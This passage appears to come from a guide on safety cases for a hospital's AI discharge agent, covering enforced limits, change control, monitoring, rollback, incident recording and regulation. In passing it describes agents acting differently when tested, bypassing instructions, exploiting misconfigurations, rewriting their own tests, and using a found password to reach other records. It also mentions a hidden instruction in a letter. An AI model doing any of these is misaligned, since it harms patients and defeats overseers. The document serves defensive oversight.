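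Enforced limits do not ensure that the actions they allow are safe. The gateway can confirm that a clinician approved 5 mg but not that 5 mg suits a patient whose kidneys are failing. The limits may also have flaws, and NIST's October practices tell developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. A safety argument based on enforced limits therefore has to include the tests of whether the agent can reach the pharmacy without going through the gateway.

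Evidence of behaviour can help assess an agent's judgement, such as whether it notices that a patient lives alone. But this evidence is statistical and tied to the cases tested, and an attacker will choose other cases. The model may also act differently if it detects that it is being tested. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that agents may bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives.

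Suppliers often list both enforced limits and prompt instructions as "guardrails". An assessor can tell which of the two a safety argument rests on by asking what would stop the agent if it attempted the forbidden action. The argument rests on an enforced limit if the records service would refuse the request, and on the agent's behaviour if only the prompt forbids the action, however firmly the prompt is worded.

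The hospital should enforce a limit wherever it can state the forbidden action exactly and the harm would be serious. Elsewhere it has to rely on the agent's behaviour, but it can reduce the possible harm by restricting the number of patients and the size of each order. The safety case should include both enforced limits and test results, because limits alone probably leave out clinical judgement and test scores alone offer little protection against an attacker.

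### What a change reopens

If the model is replaced, the record-access test result remains valid because the test never involved the model, but the evidence from the 3,000 discharges must be reassessed. The hospital should decide which evidence each type of change affects before a change arrives, when nobody is under pressure to approve it.

| Change trigger | Evidence it reopens | Evidence that usually stands |
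|---|---|---|
| Model | Simulated discharges, fault tests and the clinicians' review test | Record-access and gateway tests |
| Prompt | Simulated discharges, and tests of any rule the edit touches | Record-access and gateway tests |
| Tool or its description | Tests of that tool, and of medicine orders in runs that offer it | Record-access tests, unless the tool brings a new credential |
| Permission | Access and revocation tests, and the list of possible harms | Tests of the wording of letters |
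| Memory | Memory tests, and every failure rate that assumed independent runs | Gateway tests |
| Partner agent | Joint fault tests, and the assumptions about that agent | Tests of the hospital's own access controls |

Even a small permission change deserves close attention because it can make a new harm possible. For example, if the agent gains permission to cancel appointments, the existing safety case has no row for mistaken cancellations. Switching on memory affects the most evidence, because a single false note can then cause errors in many runs.

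Some triggers come from outside the software. The ward might begin to admit patients with a condition that was rare in the tests, or researchers might publish a new method of attack. The hospital might also never hear of a change, such as a care company replacing its agent overnight, so the contract should require notice. For a hosted model, staff can send the same 50 test cases each morning and investigate any clear shift in the answers. This check would catch a large change but could miss one that affects only unusual patients.

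If the model changes four times a year, repeating the 3,000 discharges and 1,320 fault runs each time takes 17,280 simulated runs and 160 reviews by clinicians, who may be harder to find than computing time. Testing a small prompt edit with only 300 runs would support a limit of about 1 wrong order in 100. To keep relying on the earlier 3,000 runs, the hospital would need to argue that the edit cannot affect medicines. That argument might hold for a new sentence about car parks, but not for an instruction to work faster.

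### Noticing that a claim has lapsed

Most assurance cases are documents that people revise at scheduled reviews. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed managing them with software that links each claim to its evidence and to measurements from the system in use. When a measurement crosses a threshold or a linked component changes, the software flags the affected part of the argument for revision. They illustrated the design with a case about a model's hacking abilities, which doesn't show that it would work in a hospital. Lee and colleagues have since built the idea into their templates, connecting safety claims to live measurements.

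Agents make such upkeep more urgent. Dykstra argues that traditional cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes managed by people, and that agentic systems can violate all three assumptions. For example, a coding agent may rewrite the tests that support a claim about its own code. For the same reason, the discharge agent should not control its approval rules, its logs, the answer key for its tests or the register of unknowns.

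Dykstra proposes two ways to check whether a safety case is being maintained. The first, "evidence linkage", is how well people can trace each claim to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. For example, an assessor could pick 20 claims and find that staff can trace 17 of them. The second, "invalidation latency", is the time between a change and the organisation recognising that old evidence no longer applies. An assessor can measure it by altering a tool in a test copy without warning and timing the response.

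Patients keep going home between a change and its discovery. At 20 discharges a day, a weekly check allows an average of 70 discharges, and at most 140, before the change is found. Comparing tool definitions before every run catches changes in the definitions before they affect any patients. If a tool's replies change but its definition doesn't, up to 140 patients can still be affected, and the hospital has to accept that risk or reduce it by testing more often.

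When a trigger fires, the agent can stay in service with less authority. Dykstra would narrow an agent's authority as the supporting evidence weakens. The discharge agent could go back to proposing every action, including transport, until the tests are complete. This works only if staff have time to read the extra proposals.

Monitoring should use the numbers in the safety case. At the tested rate of 0.27%, the agent should propose about 1.6 wrong medicine orders in 600 discharges, or 30 days. Five or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so five is a reasonable threshold for stopping to investigate. Finding none in a month would happen by chance about one month in five, but it could also mean that clinicians have stopped reading the orders. Planting a few known errors each month, and blocking them before they reach the pharmacy, helps to distinguish between these explanations.

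The Australian Signals Directorate recommends monitoring the agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, and using several independent monitors to check the agent's reports against system logs. It acknowledges that agents can act faster than people can monitor them and that their logs are often long and repetitive. A hospital with a small team would do better to watch ten measurements that could invalidate a claim in the safety argument than to collect everything and read little of it.

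### Going back to an earlier version

The same guidance recommends keeping a way to return to a version known to behave well. To do this, the hospital has to restore the whole tested configuration. Suppose version 15 combines a new model with a new tool that records doses in tablets, and the agent starts proposing odd orders. Restoring only the old model would pair it with the new tool, a combination nobody has tested. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the hospital may have no tested configuration to restore.

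The last resort is for staff to do the work themselves. If one discharge takes 45 minutes by hand, 20 a day take 15 hours of staff time, which a ward might be able to cover for a week. At 200 a day, the hospital would need 150 hours, or about 19 extra eight-hour shifts. A hospital that has reassigned those staff can no longer switch the agent off safely, so the assurance case should limit the agent's expansion to a level at which staff could still take over.

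Restoring an earlier version of the agent doesn't cancel the orders or recall the letters that the faulty version sent, so staff also need a list of everything the faulty version did. Someone has to check the patients on that list before the agent resumes.

### What to record after something goes wrong

The ten US practices of October 2026 cover five stages of an incident. To prepare, organisations put technical controls in place and train people to respond. To detect problems, they monitor for unexpected activity and check that the monitors work and are secure. They respond by preserving evidence and shutting down unwanted activity, and recover by testing and strengthening containment before any agent resumes. Finally, they coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

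NIST and its partners wrote these practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to those that deploy such agents. Two that a hospital can easily adopt are rehearsing an incident and giving outsiders a way to report one. For example, the community nurse may be the first to notice that the agent has sent someone home without tablets.

The practices define an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's limits on its task or on human oversight. A near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. "Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker told the agent to take. Under these definitions:

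- If the agent finds a password in a log and opens another ward's records with it, that is a control incident.
- If it does the same because of a hidden instruction in a letter, the hospital has suffered an attack, which the definition treats differently.
- If it tries to widen its own permissions and the system refuses, that is probably a near-miss.
- If it proposes a wrong dose and a clinician approves it, no control has failed, but the patient may still come to harm.

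The hospital should record all four in one place, because staff often won't know which kind they are dealing with until an investigation is under way. NSA (2026), in its announcement of the practices, describes control incidents as actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. The definition in the practices also covers incidents that affect nobody outside the organisation. The hospital should use that broader definition, since it can learn from a failure before anyone is hurt.

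Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts what a report on a security incident involving an agent should contain. Besides logs of messages, tools and memory, the report would compare the agent's design with what happened, including which tools it could have used and which it did use, and how much autonomy it was supposed to have and how much it had. For example, a design document may require clinical approval, while the log shows a clinician approving 30 orders in a minute. The report would also record whose identity the agent used for each tool call, where the request began and which components trusted each other. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which of these proposed items should be mandatory.

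Some of this evidence, such as the text in the model's context, may exist only while the run lasts. Staff should therefore hold any dangerous orders and save a copy of the context before they stop the agent, provided that waiting would not put a patient at risk. Published reports should give less detail than the full records. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could provoke an incident to make the resulting report reveal confidential information.

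People are also less likely to report their mistakes if they expect punishment. European aviation law makes reporting compulsory, but it also protects those who report and removes their identities from the reports. A nurse who approved a wrong order under time pressure needs similar protection, or the hospital will learn about the agent's failures only from patients.

After an incident, someone should compare the incident record with the assurance case to find which assumption was false. If every assumption held, the argument itself had a gap. Fixing only the software would leave the flaw in the assurance case for the next version.

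### Objections to safety cases

A system can have a large file of claims and evidence and still be unsafe. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, the *Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed dangers it should have caught. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated much of the work as paperwork. Many hazards were still open or unclassified when they handed over the safety case.

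A hospital could make the same mistake by treating 10,000 discharges without a complaint as proof that the agent is safe. That record provides little evidence about a change made last week, and it leaves out errors that patients never recognised.

Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a broader objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount signs that it isn't. They often write the safety case after the main design decisions, when changes are expensive. Leveson also found little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer. The alternative is to ask how the system could cause an accident, early enough to change the design.

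Defenders reply that these are faults of badly made cases. The Haddon-Cave review proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand and written by people who know the equipment. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) asks those who write a case to look for "defeaters", facts that would overturn a claim, and to record how they dealt with each. The last column of the hospital's table uses this idea.

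This only partly answers the charge of bias, because the people who choose the defeaters may avoid the awkward ones. The failed review test came to light because someone outside the project asked about the screens. The hospital should have at least one independent clinician and one security tester try to refute the safety case, and give them the power to stop the launch. Leveson's point about missing empirical evidence still stands, and there is even less experience with agents to draw on.

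A team can also combine the methods. The six cyber agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, which Leveson developed, for finding dangers in the interactions between agents, people and tools. The team can start with that analysis, then use an assurance case to record what it did about each danger. If it produces only the assurance case, it risks the problem that the *Nimrod Review* described.

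### What official bodies ask for

The six agencies' guidance of May 2026 advises organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which excludes work involving patient records or blood thinners. The guidance is not legally binding. It also includes controls for high-stakes actions, such as human approval, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to go beyond such tasks. A hospital that does so should record its reasons and who accepted the risk. Booking transport with no diagnosis attached is much closer to a low-risk, non-sensitive task.

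Singapore takes a more permissive approach. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Under this voluntary framework, organisations should assess and limit risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. Each organisation decides which tasks are suitable and limits the agent's access and autonomy accordingly.

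US federal agencies must select their security controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, and an overlay adapts that catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned overlays for single agents and for multi-agent systems, but neither had appeared as a draft when NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026. The only draft available was an annotated outline for predictive AI. No supplier can validly claim to comply with NIST's agent overlay until it is published. The overlays will concentrate on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so complying with them won't show that an agent makes sound clinical choices.

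The ten US practices are also voluntary, although the NSA and its partners "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt them. The areas for future work listed in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, include updating NIST's general incident-response guidelines and clarifying how developers, deployers and users should divide their responsibilities. Until that division is clarified, a hospital will have to settle it by contract.

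The EU's AI Act is binding law, but amendments have postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Whether the discharge agent is high-risk will depend on its intended purpose. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems starts on 2 August 2026. This duty applies only when there is harm, so it would not cover a break-in that the hospital stops before anyone is harmed.

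The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that bought a high-risk agent for scheduling and let it adjust doses could become legally responsible as its provider. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance don't count as substantial.

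Medical device regulators have developed change control further. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, and how the manufacturer will test and introduce each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Mirto and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, while its wider guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a draft.

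In Europe, the Medical Devices Regulation already imposes binding duties to document devices and monitor them after sale. If an outside certification body has approved a device, it must also approve changes that could affect the device's safety or performance. Guidance on how these rules fit with the AI Act is not binding, according to Mirto and colleagues.

Even if the discharge agent is not a medical device, the hospital can borrow the FDA's format. It might agree in advance that a new version of the same model may go live if it proposes no more than eight seriously wrong orders in 3,000 simulated discharges and passes every fault test. Such a plan cannot cover an update that the supplier makes without telling anyone, so the hospital still needs its daily test cases for that.

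### Existing security rules or separate governance

The six agencies argue that organisations should manage agent security within their existing cyber security frameworks. AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many familiar attacks. A hospital, for example, already has people who manage passwords, monitor networks and respond to break-ins. A separate AI team could duplicate their work, or miss a stolen key because it was looking for strange model behaviour.

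Reid and colleagues argue that the interactions between agents should be governed as well. The three ward agents that reserve too many cars haven't broken into anything, and each uses its permissions correctly, so a security team would have no incident to investigate. When agents belong to different organisations, no single security team can see or stop them all, so the organisations need shared rules, joint tests and agreed powers to intervene.

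The agencies, NIST and Dykstra disagree less than they appear to. The agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people doesn't always suit autonomous agents, and they recommend studying the whole system because risks often arise from interactions. NIST is working within its existing catalogue but plans a separate overlay for multi-agent systems. Dykstra also wants to keep established controls, but argues that existing frameworks largely assume that changes don't happen at machine speed and that the acting system can't alter the evidence.

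Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects other people from the system. This distinction helps to divide the work. The hospital's security team should be responsible for the agent's credentials, network access and response to attacks. A senior clinician should be responsible for whether patients get home safely, with authority over the ward targets, the approval rules and the terms of the care company's contract. If the two disagree about restarting the agent after an incident, it should stay off until both agree.
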